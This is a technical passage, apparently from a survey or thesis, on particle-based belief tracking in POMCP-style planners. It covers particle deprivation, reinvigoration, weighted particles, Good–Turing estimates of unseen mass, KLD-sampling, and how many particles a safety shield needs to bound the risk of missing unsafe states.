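Every new particle is the successor of an old one, so an error in one step carries over to the next. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026) point out in *Belief Embedding Tree Search* that resampling, which draws a new set from the old one, never introduces a state that the old set lacked. The losses therefore compound over a run.

The end result is particle deprivation, in which no particle remains near the true state. *Counter-Hypothetical Particle Filters for Single Object Pose Tracking* (2023), a paper on estimating the position and orientation of objects, attributes deprivation to a poor initial set, movements the model leaves out, or a series of unlucky draws. Silver and Veness acknowledge that it can happen in POMCP after many steps.

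Whether the loss is permanent depends on the problem. In the grid, particles in other cells can later move into the cell where the robot is, because several cells lead to the same neighbour. In Rocksample, the quality of a rock doesn't change until the robot samples it, so if every particle in which the third rock is dangerous disappears, no later update can restore that possibility.

A particle set can lose an unsafe state by chance, even without a misleading observation. Suppose each update draws $K$ new particles at random, with replacement, from the $K$ old ones, and the robot learns nothing about the rock. If only one particle includes the dangerous rock, the next set will have no copy of that particle about 37% of the time.

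Larger shares take longer to disappear. Suppose the exact belief that the rock is dangerous stays at 20%. The share of particles in which the rock is dangerous also stays at 20% on average, but in any one run it drifts at random until it settles at 0% or 100%. For the average to stay at 20%, it must settle at 0% in four runs out of five, and the particles then exclude the danger even though the exact belief is still 20%. With $K$ particles, the drift takes about $K$ updates on average, or about 25 updates for 25 particles and 10,000 for 10,000. Few robot runs last 10,000 steps, so a set of that many particles protects states with a large share well against drift. This holds only if the set keeps its full size and variety, and a few steps with a small set can undo the protection.

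The clearest sign of deprivation is a real observation that no particle can reproduce. Rejection sampling then never finishes. In the version that reuses the search tree, the node for the real history is missing or empty, so the next search has no particles to sample. The developer has to decide in advance how the planner will respond. In the *Missingness-MDPs* experiments, POMCP received the true belief at this point, but a deployed robot can't get the true belief. It needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the particles, such as a separate emergency controller.

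An empty particle set gives a warning only after the robot has moved, because that is when the observation arrives. There may be no warning at all if $g_{14}$ and $g_{15}$ produce the same sensor reading, because particles in $g_{14}$ will then match the reading of a robot that has just hit the obstacle in $g_{15}$.

A drop in the share of simulations that reproduce the real observation is an earlier warning. This share estimates how probable the observation was under the belief the particles represent. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses a similar trigger for weighted particles, where each weight measures how well a particle fits the observation. When the total weight of the $K$ particles falls below $K$, the algorithm adds new particles. A low share is a good reason to check the belief, but it doesn't prove the belief wrong, since rare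 observations also occur when the belief is right.

### Adding particles back

Particle reinvigoration is the usual response to deprivation. In their two largest problems, Silver and Veness added $n/16$ new particles after each real step, where $n$ is the number of simulations. With 40,000 simulations, they would add 2,500 particles. If only 25 particles survived the last observation, 99% of the resulting set would be altered copies of those 25.

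The alterations follow rules written for each problem. In Battleship, a rule makes one of three changes to a copy of an existing particle:

- It swaps the positions of two ships of different sizes.
- It swaps two smaller ships into the place of one larger ship.
- It moves one to four ships to new random positions, and keeps the result if it is legal.

In partially observable Pac-Man, the rule moves one or two ghosts to random positions and keeps the new particle if it is consistent with the last observation.

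These rules restore some variety, but they don't guarantee that the set covers every possible state. They alter surviving particles at random, and a few thousand altered copies are a tiny sample of $10^{18}$ states. A rule also restores variety only in the parts of the state it changes. The Pac-Man rule moves ghosts, so it cannot bring back a lost arrangement of food pellets. An engineer who writes such a rule for a robot has to anticipate which kind of state will go missing, and the rule is unlikely to restore a hazard the engineer forgot.

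Reinvigoration can also add states that the history rules out. Suppose Pac-Man saw an empty corridor one step ago, and no ghost could have reached it since. If the corridor is now out of sight, the rule can still put a ghost there because it checks only the last observation. In Battleship, if "legal" refers only to the rules for placing ships, a moved ship could cover a cell where an earlier shot missed.

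A few impossible particles may be acceptable in a planner that maximises average return, but in a shield they cause false alarms. If the robot is certainly in $g_{12}$ and a rule adds a copy of that particle one cell to the east, the shield may block a move east because it is unsafe from the copy's cell, even though it is harmless from $g_{12}$. Added particles also change the proportions of the set, so a failure probability estimated from the set no longer reflects the belief.

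Drawing new particles from the old belief also favours the states already in it. *Unsupervised Active Visual Search with Monte Carlo planning under Uncertain Detections* (Taioli, Giuliari and colleagues, 2023) used POMCP for a robot that searches a mapped apartment for an object, whose location is the hidden part of the state. With few simulations, some valid locations dropped out of the belief, and reinvigoration favoured the remaining locations, making them even more common. *POMP++* (2021) reports a related problem in unmapped buildings, where newly discovered locations received too little probability because the added particles came from the old belief.

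Taioli and colleagues replaced this update with a list of the locations the robot hasn't yet observed. After each step, the planner draws a new set of particles uniformly from the list, so a location missing from one set can return in the next. They compared the two updates using 1,024 simulations and perfect object labels in place of a real detector. In the three hardest apartments, which have many possible locations, the average success rate rose from 48% to 70%. In the two easiest, it stayed about the same, at 84% and 83%. We would expect this pattern if lost locations caused the failures.

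With a real object detector, the average success rate over all eight apartments rose only from 40% to 44%. Missed detections could explain part of the difference, because the robot removes the object's true location from its list when the detector overlooks the object. The rule for removing locations limits how well the robot can rebuild its belief from the list. The experiment measured whether the robot found the object, so it shows that lost states impair a planner but not how often they cause harm.

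Another approach is to draw a fixed share of the particles from a wide distribution that ignores the current set. *Counter-Hypothetical Particle Filters* gives the example of a uniform distribution over the relevant region. In a grid of 36 cells, 100 uniform draws would include any given cell about 94% of the time, but 100 such draws would be useless in Battleship. In both problems, many of the draws would contradict the history.

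*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) avoids such contradictions by sampling new particles conditional on the whole history and the initial belief. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which accepts or rejects each of a long series of small random changes so that the results follow the desired distribution. The new particles need not descend from the surviving particles, but they are still random samples, so a state that is rare under the exact belief will be just as rare among them.

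Solinas and colleagues train a neural network to generate a fresh particle set at every step from a compressed description of the belief, so losses from repeated resampling don't accumulate. They warn that the belief can still collapse beyond recovery if one update loses most or all of its support, though they say this happens only in extreme cases. A learned generator is also not guaranteed to produce a rare unsafe state.

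### Continuous observations

If the robot measures a distance or an angle as a real number, two simulations have zero probability of producing the same reading. POMCP then creates a new node for every simulation, so each node holds at most one particle. In the pseudocode of Silver and Veness, it holds none, because the simulation that creates a node doesn't store its state there. The real reading won't match any of these nodes either, which leaves the next step without particles. *Generalized Object Search* (2023) notes that exact matching also depletes the particles when there are very many possible discrete observations.

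Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *POMCPOW*, first tried limiting the number of observation nodes under each action. Once the search reaches the limit, it continues from an earlier observation instead of adding a new one. The tree can then grow deeper, but each node still holds a single state. They prove that the action values converge to those of a planner that treats the true state as known after the next move. Those values include no benefit from gathering information, so more simulations only bring the search closer to the wrong answer. A shield that tests the particle sets inside the tree has a similar problem, because a set with one state cannot reveal a conflict between two possible states.

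An experiment demonstrated the effect on an agent that must reach a small target but can measure its position accurately only in a lit area elsewhere. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the results below are averages over 500 runs.

| Planner | Simulations | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Moves straight to its estimate of the target | none | −15.75 |
| POMCP with limited observation nodes | 1,000,000 | −15.70 |
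| POMCPOW | 10,000 | −9.27 |
| POMCPOW | 1,000,000 | −6.38 |
| Tree with 100 weighted particles per node | 100,000 | −5.61 |

Every planner tracked the real state with a separate filter of one million particles, but the modified POMCP still did no better than an agent that ignores its uncertainty. A very large particle set at the root doesn't help if the sets deeper in the tree each contain one state.

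POMCPOW solves this problem with weights. When a simulation arrives in state $s'$, the planner adds $s'$ to the chosen observation node even if the simulation produced a different reading. It weights the state by $Z(o \mid s, a, s')$, the probability density of the node's observation $o$ in that state. The search then continues from a state sampled in proportion to these weights. A node gains particles with each visit, whereas in the tree with 100 particles per node, each set stays fixed after the first visit. Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that a fixed set may never include a valuable state, however long the search runs. It could miss a dangerous state for the same reason.

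Weights also help with discrete observations. If the sensor that is right 90% of the time reports $g_{12}$ in the earlier ten-particle example, the eight particles in $g_{12}$ get a weight of 0.9 each and the two in $g_{13}$ get 0.1 each. The weighted share of $g_{13}$ is $0.2 / 7.4$, or 2.7%, which is the exact belief. If the planner instead drew ten unweighted particles from this belief, $g_{13}$ would have no particles 76% of the time.

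The planner then needs a formula for the observation density, so a black-box simulator is no longer enough. *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) describes a substitute for cases where no such formula exists, which uses a bell curve to measure how close the simulated observation is to the real one. The width of the curve is another setting that can distort the belief.

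Rounding the readings into bins is simpler and works with any simulator. It is also conservative, because every state that could have produced the exact reading could also have produced a reading in the same bin. A finite sample may still miss some of these states. Wide bins discard information, however, and can make a shield block harmless actions.

Weighted particle sets can also fail because the weights of a few particles typically grow much larger than the rest, as Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) explain in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*. Even in a set of 10,000 particles, nearly all the weight can end up on a handful. *Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) finds the standard filter least accurate when a single observation is very informative, because few of the simulated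 states then fit it. According to Solinas and colleagues, the number of particles needed to prevent this concentration grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

Engineers usually monitor the concentration with the effective sample size. For weights $w_i$ that sum to one, it is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of particles when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one particle has nearly all the weight. The planner in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) resamples when this size drops below a threshold. Resampling copies the heavy particles and discards most of the light ones. This evens out the weights but tends to delete the unlikely states that a shield has to check. A shield should therefore test the weighted set before resampling and count every particle with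 a weight above zero.

The effective sample size also doesn't show whether states are already missing from the particle set. In the grid example with the sensor reading, it is 8.4 out of a possible 10 while $g_{13}$ is still in the set. If resampling left ten equally weighted copies of $g_{12}$, it would rise to 10 even though $g_{13}$ had been lost.

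## How many particles a given level of safety needs

The number of particles a planner needs depends mainly on how unlikely the dangerous states are. If the particles are independent draws from the true belief, short formulas give this number for one state, for several states, and for a run of many steps. POMCP's updates don't produce independent draws, because each particle set is generated from the previous one, so an ordinary POMCP planner will usually need more particles than the numbers below.

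### The chance of missing a state

Suppose a state has probability $p$ under the current belief. One particle misses it with probability $1-p$, so $K$ independent particles all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^K \le e^{-pK}$$

To bring this chance down to a chosen level $d$, it is enough to have

$$K \ge \frac{\ln(1/d)}{p}$$

| Probability of the state | Particles | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
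| 0.04 | 50 | 13% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 138,000 | about one in a million |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 million | about one in a million |

A state that is ten times less likely needs ten times as many particles. Requiring stricter confidence adds far fewer particles, because $d$ appears only inside the logarithm. Lowering the chance of a miss from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the number.

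If there are $m$ dangerous states, each with a probability of at least $p$, the chance of missing at least one is at most the sum of the chances of missing each, so $K \ge \ln(m/d)/p$ particles keep it below $d$. With 20 such states at $p = 0.0001$ and $d$ at one in a million, the planner needs about 168,000 particles, only a fifth more than for one state. To cover all 20 at each of 100 steps, it needs about 214,000, provided that none of them ever becomes less likely than 0.0001. This condition often fails, as the rock example below shows.

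The first row of the table describes the robot's second move east in the grid, which has a 4% risk of ending in the obstacle if the sensor provides no information. If the planner draws 50 particles and passes each through the simulator once, it misses the collision 13% of the time. If it lists every successor of each particle, it finds the collision as long as at least one particle is in $g_{13}$, where the robot is with probability 0.2. All 50 particles miss that cell with probability $0.8^{50}$, or about 0.0014%. Listing the successors therefore makes a miss about 9,000 times less likely with the same number of particles.

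### From missing states to a probability of harm

A missing state causes harm only if the robot is actually in it. This makes it possible to bound the probability of harm over a whole run, even when the planner cannot cover every state. The derivation below is original, except for the bound on the unseen mass, which Berend and Kontorovich (2011) prove in *The Missing Mass Problem*. It rests on three assumptions:

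- Before each action, the planner draws $K$ new particles independently from the exact belief.
- The shield tests every successor of every particle, together with every observation that the successor can produce.
- The robot can stop safely if the shield blocks all its actions.

If one of the particles matches the robot's true state, the shield has tested every state that the chosen action can lead to from there, including the one the robot is about to enter. Since the shield approved the action, that next state belongs to a winning support, and winning supports contain no unsafe states. The next move can therefore cause harm only if no particle matches the true state.

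Given the history, the true state is itself a random draw from the belief, and it is independent of the particles. The probability that no particle matches it is therefore the unseen mass $U$, the total belief probability of all states without a particle. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \sum_{s} b(s)\,\big(1-b(s)\big)^K$$

because each state contributes its own probability if all $K$ particles miss it. Adding up the steps gives a bound for a run of $T$ steps:

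$$\Pr(\text{harm within } T \text{ steps}) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}[U_t]$$

To use this bound without knowing the belief, consider how much a single state of probability $x$ can contribute. The function $x(1-x)^K$ has the derivative $(1-x)^{K-1}\big(1-(K+1)x\big)$, so it peaks at $x = 1/(K+1)$. Its value there is

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{K+1}\right)^{K+1} < \frac{1}{eK}$$

A belief with $m$ possible states therefore has an expected unseen mass below $m/(eK)$, and the probability of harm over $T$ steps is below $mT/(eK)$. States that would get about one particle on average add the most to the unseen mass, because more likely states are rarely missing from the particles and the robot is rarely in less likely ones.

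With 20 possible states and 10,000 particles, the bound is 0.074% per step, or 7.4% over 100 steps. A chance constraint of 1% for the whole run would need about 74,000 particles. A target of one in a million would need about 740 million particles. A computer that draws a million particles per second would take 12 minutes to prepare each move. The bound never reaches zero, so it cannot prove that an almost-sure specification is met.

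Berend and Kontorovich prove that the bound cannot be improved much when the belief is unknown. For 20 states and 10,000 particles, a belief close to the worst case gives 19 states a probability of one in 10,001 each and the remaining state about 99.8%. Its expected unseen mass is 0.070%, close to the bound of 0.074%. A robot has this kind of belief when it is almost certain of its position but cannot rule out a few alternatives.

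However, a run would come close to the bound only if the belief were this unfavourable at every step. If the designer knows that every possible state always has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, the expected unseen mass is at most $(1-p_{\min})^K$. With $p_{\min} = 0.0001$, about 184,000 particles are enough for a one-in-a-million target over 100 steps. Most of the 740 million particles are therefore needed only because the designer does not know how small the probabilities can become.

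The designer can also reduce $m$ by counting only the states with an unsafe successor, because the next move can cause harm only from those states. If two of the 20 possible states have an unsafe successor, meeting the one-in-a-million target takes about 74 million particles instead of 740 million.

A similar bound holds if the planner calls the simulator once per particle, as in prior pruning. Harm then requires the robot to enter an unsafe state that none of the $K$ simulated successors reached. With $u$ unsafe states within reach, the probability of this is below $u/(eK)$ for an action fixed in advance. But the planner chooses its action after the simulations, and may choose one that looked safe only by luck. Summing over all $|A|$ actions gives a bound of $|A|u/(eK)$ per step. With four actions, one obstacle within reach and 10,000 particles, this is about 0.015%.

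The assumption that the robot can stop safely matters because a missing state can cause a false safe verdict even when the particles include the true state, and the shield may later have to block every action. A warehouse robot can usually stop and wait for help, but an aircraft cannot, and a robot with a draining battery can do so only for a while. In the last two cases, the designer has to count blocking every action as harm, so the particles must cover every possible state and the requirement is again $K \ge \ln(m/d)/p$.

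### Why no fixed number of particles is enough for ever

In practice, $p$ is rarely constant. Each observation that is evidence against a state lowers that state's probability without ruling it out, so the number of particles needed to cover the state grows during the run.

Suppose that a robot has to decide whether a rock is dangerous. Both possibilities are equally likely at first, and the robot's sensor is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A favourable reading is four times as likely from a harmless rock as from a dangerous one. After $n$ favourable readings, the probability that the rock is dangerous is therefore

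$$p_n = \frac{1}{1+4^n}$$

| Favourable readings | Probability that the rock is dangerous | Chance that 10,000 particles miss this | Particles for a one-in-a-million chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.098% | 0.006% | 14,000 |
| 6 | 0.024% | 8.7% | 57,000 |
| 7 | 0.0061% | 54% | 226,000 |
| 8 | 0.0015% | 86% | 905,000 |
| 10 | 0.000095% | 99% | 14.5 million |

After five readings, 10,000 particles almost always include the dangerous case, but after seven they omit it more often than not. The true belief support still contains both cases, so a shield that checks the full support would keep forbidding the agent to collect the rock, while one that checks only the particles would usually allow it.

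Whether this matters depends on the safety requirement. After seven favourable readings, the probability that the rock is dangerous but no particle represents it as dangerous is about 0.0033%. A 1% chance constraint easily allows this risk, although a robot that collects 1,000 such rocks would face a total risk of about 3%. An almost-sure specification doesn't allow collecting even one.

The growth is exponential in general. Let $\beta$ be the lowest probability of any possible start state, $\rho$ the lowest nonzero transition probability, and $z$ the lowest nonzero observation probability. At least one path through the model leads to each state in the support after $t$ steps and fits all the observations. The joint probability of that path and those observations is at least $\beta(\rho z)^t$. Bayes' theorem then divides by the total probability of the observations, which is at most 1, so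 the result can only increase. In the worst case, covering all $m$ states therefore requires no more than

$$K = \frac{\ln(m/d)}{\beta\,(\rho z)^t}$$

This bound is also an original derivation. For the rock, $\beta$ is 0.5, $\rho$ is 1 because the rock never changes, and $z$ is 0.2. The bound then grows fivefold with each reading, while the number of particles actually needed grows about fourfold. After 20 favourable readings, keeping the chance of missing the dangerous case to one in a million would require about 15 trillion particles. Unlikely movements also increase the number needed. For example, a robot that overshoots with probability 0.2 does so six times in a row with probability 0.000064.

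Some models prevent this decay because their hidden state keeps changing. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* relies on an assumption of this kind, called a Doeblin condition. It requires that, whatever the current state, there is at least a fixed positive probability that the next state is drawn from one common distribution. If that distribution includes the dangerous state, each move ensures that state has at least a minimum probability, although the next observation may still reduce it. A model in which a rock's quality never changes doesn't meet the condition.

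Weighted particles can also help. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), each particle is drawn independently from the distribution of states predicted without any observations, and the observations change only its weight. The $p$ in the formula for missing a state is then the state's probability before the observations. In the rock example this stays at one half, so about 5,000 of 10,000 particles would include a dangerous rock however many favourable readings arrive.

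This advantage lasts only until the planner resamples, and large problems require resampling because the weights soon concentrate on a few particles. Weights also don't help with states that are unlikely because of the robot's movements.

If the state includes a continuous quantity such as position, any finite set of particles leaves an unseen mass of 1, because a single exact position usually has probability zero. The planner therefore has to divide the space into cells and count a cell as covered if it contains a particle. For the harm bound to apply, the shield must then test every state in an occupied cell, because a particle a few centimetres from a ledge may be safe even if the robot, in the same cell, is not.

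Fox (2003), in *Adapting the Sample Size in Particle Filters Through KLD-Sampling*, tracked a robot on a map of 54 by 18 metres using cells of 50 by 50 centimetres and 10 degrees of heading. If the whole rectangle were accessible, there would be about 140,000 cells. If the robot were equally likely to be in any of them, 100,000 particles, the most that Fox allowed, would leave 49% of its belief unseen on average. Bringing the bound down to 1% per step would take about 5.1 million particles, and halving the cell size in all three dimensions would multiply that number by eight. Once the robot has narrowed its position down to 200 cells, about 7,400 particles are enough for the same 1% bound.

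No general formula gives the number of particles needed when a belief has infinitely many possible states. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any rate of decrease, however slow, there is a belief whose expected unseen mass falls more slowly as particles are added. Lim and colleagues can still bound the error in a planner's action values, and their bound doesn't depend directly on the number of states, because an average can be accurate even if the sample misses many unlikely states.

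### Estimating the unseen mass from the particles

A designer who doesn't know the belief's probabilities can estimate the unseen mass from the particles themselves. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of states that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by the number of particles:

$$G = \frac{\#\{\text{states with exactly one particle}\}}{K}$$

The share of particles that are each the only one in their state estimates how often a new draw would land in an unseen state. If 30 of 10,000 particles are each the only one in their state, the estimate is 0.3%. This works because, if we remove one particle and treat it as a new draw, its state is missing from the remaining particles exactly when no other particle shared it.

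Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, prove that its average error is at most $1/K$. They also prove an upper limit for the unseen mass, which they call the missing mass. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$U \le G + (2\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{K}}$$

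This holds for every distribution, but with 10,000 particles and 95% confidence, the margin adds 9.2 percentage points to the estimate. A newer inequality, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates, limits how far the unseen mass can rise above its expected value. Combining it with the other steps of McAllester and Schapire's proof reduces the margin to $(1+\sqrt{2})\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/K}$, or 4.6 percentage points. Even if no state occurs exactly once, certifying an unseen mass below 0.1% this way would take about 21 million particles.

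The typical error is smaller than these margins suggest. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most about $0.618/K$ for large samples. With 10,000 particles, the typical error is therefore at most 0.8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a particle set that misses 5% of the belief, but not to distinguish an unseen mass of 0.01% from one of 0.1%.

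We would therefore use the estimate as a warning, not as proof of safety. If it is 3%, the harm bound for the next step is also about 3%, and the set is much too small for most purposes. An estimate of zero is much less informative. In the rock example with seven favourable readings, 54% of particle sets contain only harmless rocks. In those sets, if nothing else about the state is uncertain, all 10,000 particles are identical, so the estimate is zero even though the support has a second state. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against treating unseen outcomes as impossible, and cites a proof that no estimator gets the ratio of estimated to true unseen mass right for every distribution.

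The estimate is most misleading for a set that has lost its variety. If 10,000 particles are copies of 25 states, each state probably occurs hundreds of times, so the estimate is zero even though the planner may have lost the true state. Resampling creates such copies, so the designer should apply the estimate only to independent draws. On a small model, a test program can draw these samples from the exact belief at selected points in a run to find out how large the set would have to be.

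For continuous states, *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the method by counting a state as seen if it lies within a chosen radius of a particle. The estimate is then the share of particles with no other particle within that radius. The designer has to choose a radius small enough that states this close together are equally safe, or have the shield test the whole area within the radius of each particle.

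### Adapting the number of particles

Most robots don't need the same number of particles throughout a run. A robot that has just started and could be anywhere needs many, while one that knows its position needs few. KLD-sampling, which Fox introduced, adjusts the number automatically. It divides the state space into bins and counts those that contain at least one particle. With $k$ such bins, the target number is

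$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\chi^2_{k-1,\,1-\delta}$$

Here $\chi^2_{k-1,1-\delta}$ is the value below which a chi-square variable with $k-1$ degrees of freedom falls with probability $1-\delta$. The algorithm draws particles one at a time, recalculates the target number of particles whenever one lands in an empty bin, and stops once it reaches the target. With an error bound $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and 99% confidence, two occupied bins require about 66 particles, and 100 occupied bins require about 1,350.

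The formula comes from the Kullback–Leibler distance between the particles' distribution $\hat p$ and the true distribution $p$:

$$D(\hat p, p) = \sum_{x} \hat p(x) \ln\frac{\hat p(x)}{p(x)}$$

For large samples, $2K$ times this distance approximately follows the chi-square distribution, so the target number keeps the distance below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. But a bin without particles has $\hat p(x) = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum. If the particles miss bins with total probability $u$ and represent the others in the right proportions, the distance is $-\ln(1-u)$, which is close to $u$ when $u$ is small. An error bound of 0.05 therefore allows a particle set that omits 4.9% of the belief. Fox tested bounds between 0.015 and 0.4, which allow omissions of 1.5% and 33%.

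This connection is useful for a chance constraint. Mismatch among the occupied bins can only increase the distance, so a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ guarantees an unseen mass of at most $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$. The designer could in principle set $\varepsilon$ to the unseen mass that the harm bound allows. With two bins, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 33,000 particles. In practice the guarantee is weaker, because the algorithm doesn't know the true number of bins and counts only the occupied ones. The chi-square approximation is also unreliable for a bin that would get less than one particle on average.

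KLD-sampling does particularly badly on the rock example. After seven favourable readings, the first particles almost certainly all contain a harmless rock, so they occupy only one bin. The algorithm then stops at its minimum, which Fox typically sets to 10 particles. Ten particles include the dangerous case only about 0.06% of the time. The error bound still holds, because omitting a state with a probability of 0.0061% produces a distance of 0.000061.

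Adaptive sampling thus reduces the particle count when a shield needs more particles. As the robot becomes more certain, the belief occupies fewer bins, so KLD-sampling uses fewer particles. Meanwhile, the remaining dangerous state becomes less likely, so the number needed to include it increases. An older method, which draws particles until their combined fit to the latest observation reaches a threshold, doesn't solve this. Each favourable reading fits nearly all the particles, so the method reaches its threshold without adding more.

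Fox also acknowledges that KLD-sampling may lose track of the true belief, because it calculates the error relative to the current estimate. Li, Sun and Sattar, in *Adapting sample size in particle filters through KLD-resampling*, similarly criticize the method for assuming that its samples come from the true belief. Their version chooses the number of particles by comparing the set before and after resampling. This limits what a single resampling step can lose, but it cannot detect a state that was missing before resampling.

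Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Online Packing-guided Search for POMDPs*, used KLD-sampling in a POMDP planner called AdaOPS. KLD-sampling sets the number of particles at the root of the search tree, and again at deeper nodes when a few particles hold most of the weight. In a task where the agent chases a target from an unknown starting position, the average return was −8.31 with adaptive counts and −8.79 without them. The belief starts out spread over the whole map and soon shrinks, the situation KLD-sampling was designed for.

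The formula made no difference in Wu and colleagues' version of Rocksample. The belief about each rock always has two bins, good and bad, so the formula always gives the minimum number of particles. They chose AdaOPS's settings, including this minimum, for the best performance, not to ensure that rare states are present. AdaOPS still achieved a higher average return than the two planners they compared it with.

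Longer planning doesn't restore a missing state in AdaOPS, because planners of this type keep a fixed belief representation at each node, as *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) points out.

Very large particle sets can take too long to update. When Fox's robot had to keep up with its sensors in real time, its average position error first fell as the sets grew and then rose, because slow updates forced it to discard sensor readings. The lowest average error was 44 centimetres with KLD-sampling and 114 centimetres with a fixed number of particles. A planner with millions of particles may therefore include more of the unlikely states but estimate the robot's position less accurately.

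We would combine an adaptive count with a minimum based on the hazards. The designer names the states that the particle set must not miss, estimates the lowest probability at which each still matters, and calculates the minimum from $\ln(m/d)/p$. KLD-sampling can then add particles when the belief is widely spread. For a single hazard with a probability of 0.0001 and an accepted one-in-a-million chance of missing it, the minimum is 138,000 particles, which exceeds Fox's maximum of 100,000.

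## What the convergence theorems do and do not promise

The particle counts so far assume that every particle is an independent draw from the exact belief, but real planners and filters build each particle set from the previous one. Several published theorems describe how their errors shrink as particles or simulations increase. Nearly all of these theorems are about averages, such as the expected return of an action. An average can be nearly exact even when the particle set is missing a possible state, so the theorems are more useful for a chance constraint than for an almost-sure specification.

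### POMCP's own theorem

Silver and Veness make separate statements about the particles and about the search. For a fixed history, they state that the approximate belief tends to the true one:

$$\lim_{K\to\infty} \hat B(s,h) = B(s,h) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

They give neither a proof nor a rate. For the search they do give a proof, under three conditions: every simulation starts from a state drawn from the true belief, the problem ends after a finite number of steps, and the exploration constant $c$ is suitable. The value of each history in the tree then converges in probability to the optimal value $V^*(h)$, and the bias shrinks with the number of visits:

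$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(h) - V^*(h)\big] = O\!\left(\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h)}\right)$$

The proof turns the POMDP into a problem without hidden states by treating each history as a state. Any policy has the same value in both problems. Drawing a hidden state and simulating forward from it produces each history with the same probability as simulating the new problem directly. POMCP's search is therefore equivalent to UCT, a tree search for fully observable problems. Kocsis and Szepesvári had already proved that UCT converges.

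At 40,000 visits, $\log N / N$ is about 0.00026, but this doesn't bound the error because the $O$ notation hides a constant that depends on the problem. The bias is also an average over many searches, and any single search has random error as well. Laser Tag, a benchmark in which one robot chases another, has about a million possible observations, a finite number, so the observations alone don't rule out convergence. Yet with one second of planning per step, POMCP scored −16.0 in Lim and colleagues' experiments, against about −9 for the best planners, because almost every simulated observation was new and the tree stayed shallow.

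Neither statement covers the combined algorithm. With a fixed particle set, more simulations bring the search closer to the optimal values for $\hat B$, not for $B$. When POMCP reuses its tree, the same simulations determine both the search error and the next particle set. In a finite problem, the search error and the particle error plausibly both vanish if the number of simulations at every step goes to infinity, but Silver and Veness don't prove this or give a convergence rate.

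For a single decision, a short calculation connects the two statements. The total variation distance between two beliefs is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of states:

$$\mathrm{TV}(b,\hat b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |b(s) - \hat b(s)|$$

The value of a fixed policy is an average over start states. If all returns lie within a range of width $W$, the policy's values under $b$ and $\hat b$ differ by at most $W \cdot \mathrm{TV}(b,\hat b)$. An agent that follows the best policy for $\hat b$ therefore loses at most twice that amount, because the values under $\hat b$ can be too low for the best policy for $b$ and too high for the chosen one.

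Suppose the returns lie between 0 and 1,000, and the particles omit $g_{13}$ but are otherwise correct. The distance is 0.027, so the agent loses at most 54 points of expected return. That loss may be acceptable in a benchmark, but the bound also holds for a policy that crashes every time the robot is in $g_{13}$.

### Particle filters over many steps

The particles in a filter interact because resampling copies some and deletes others. *A survey of convergence results on particle filtering methods for practitioners* (2002) points out that the classical limit theorems for independent samples therefore don't apply.

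Crisan and Doucet, in *Convergence of Sequential Monte Carlo Methods*, prove a bound for a broad class of filters. Let $f$ be any bounded function of the state, $\|f\|$ its largest absolute value, $\hat b_t(f)$ its average over the particles at step $t$, and $b_t(f)$ its exact average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat b_t(f) - b_t(f))^2\big] \le \frac{c_t\,\|f\|^2}{K}$$

The typical error falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many particles. The main conditions are that the particle weights are bounded and that resampling doesn't distort the proportions too much. The proof is by induction on the updates and shows that if the squared error is of order $1/K$ before an update, it is still of order $1/K$ after the filter moves, weights and resamples the particles, but with a larger constant.

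That constant can grow very quickly. For the simplest filter, which moves particles with the model, weights them by the observation and draws $K$ new ones at random, the recursion in the proof reduces to

$$\sqrt{c_t} = 1 + 2r_t\,\big(1+\sqrt{c_{t-1}}\big), \qquad c_0 = 1$$

Here $r_t$ is the highest likelihood of the observation in any state, divided by its average likelihood under the predicted belief. A surprising observation makes $r_t$ large. Even if the observations contain no information, so that $r_t = 1$, the constant reaches about 17 million after ten steps. Guaranteeing a typical error of at most 0.01 with this bound would then require 168 billion particles. The true error is much smaller, because in this special case moving and resampling each add at most $\|f\|^2/K$ to the squared error. That gives a constant of 21 after ten steps and a requirement of 210,000 particles. The theorem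 proves that the filter converges, but an engineer cannot use its constant to choose a particle count.

Crisan and Doucet note that an error bound with a constant independent of time requires further assumptions about the system and its observations. Convergence at each step doesn't prevent the error from growing over time. In a simulation in *Uniform Time Average Consistency* (2008), a standard particle filter and a naive Monte Carlo method both converge as the number of particles increases, but the naive method's error grows rapidly over time, while the filter's appears not to depend on time.

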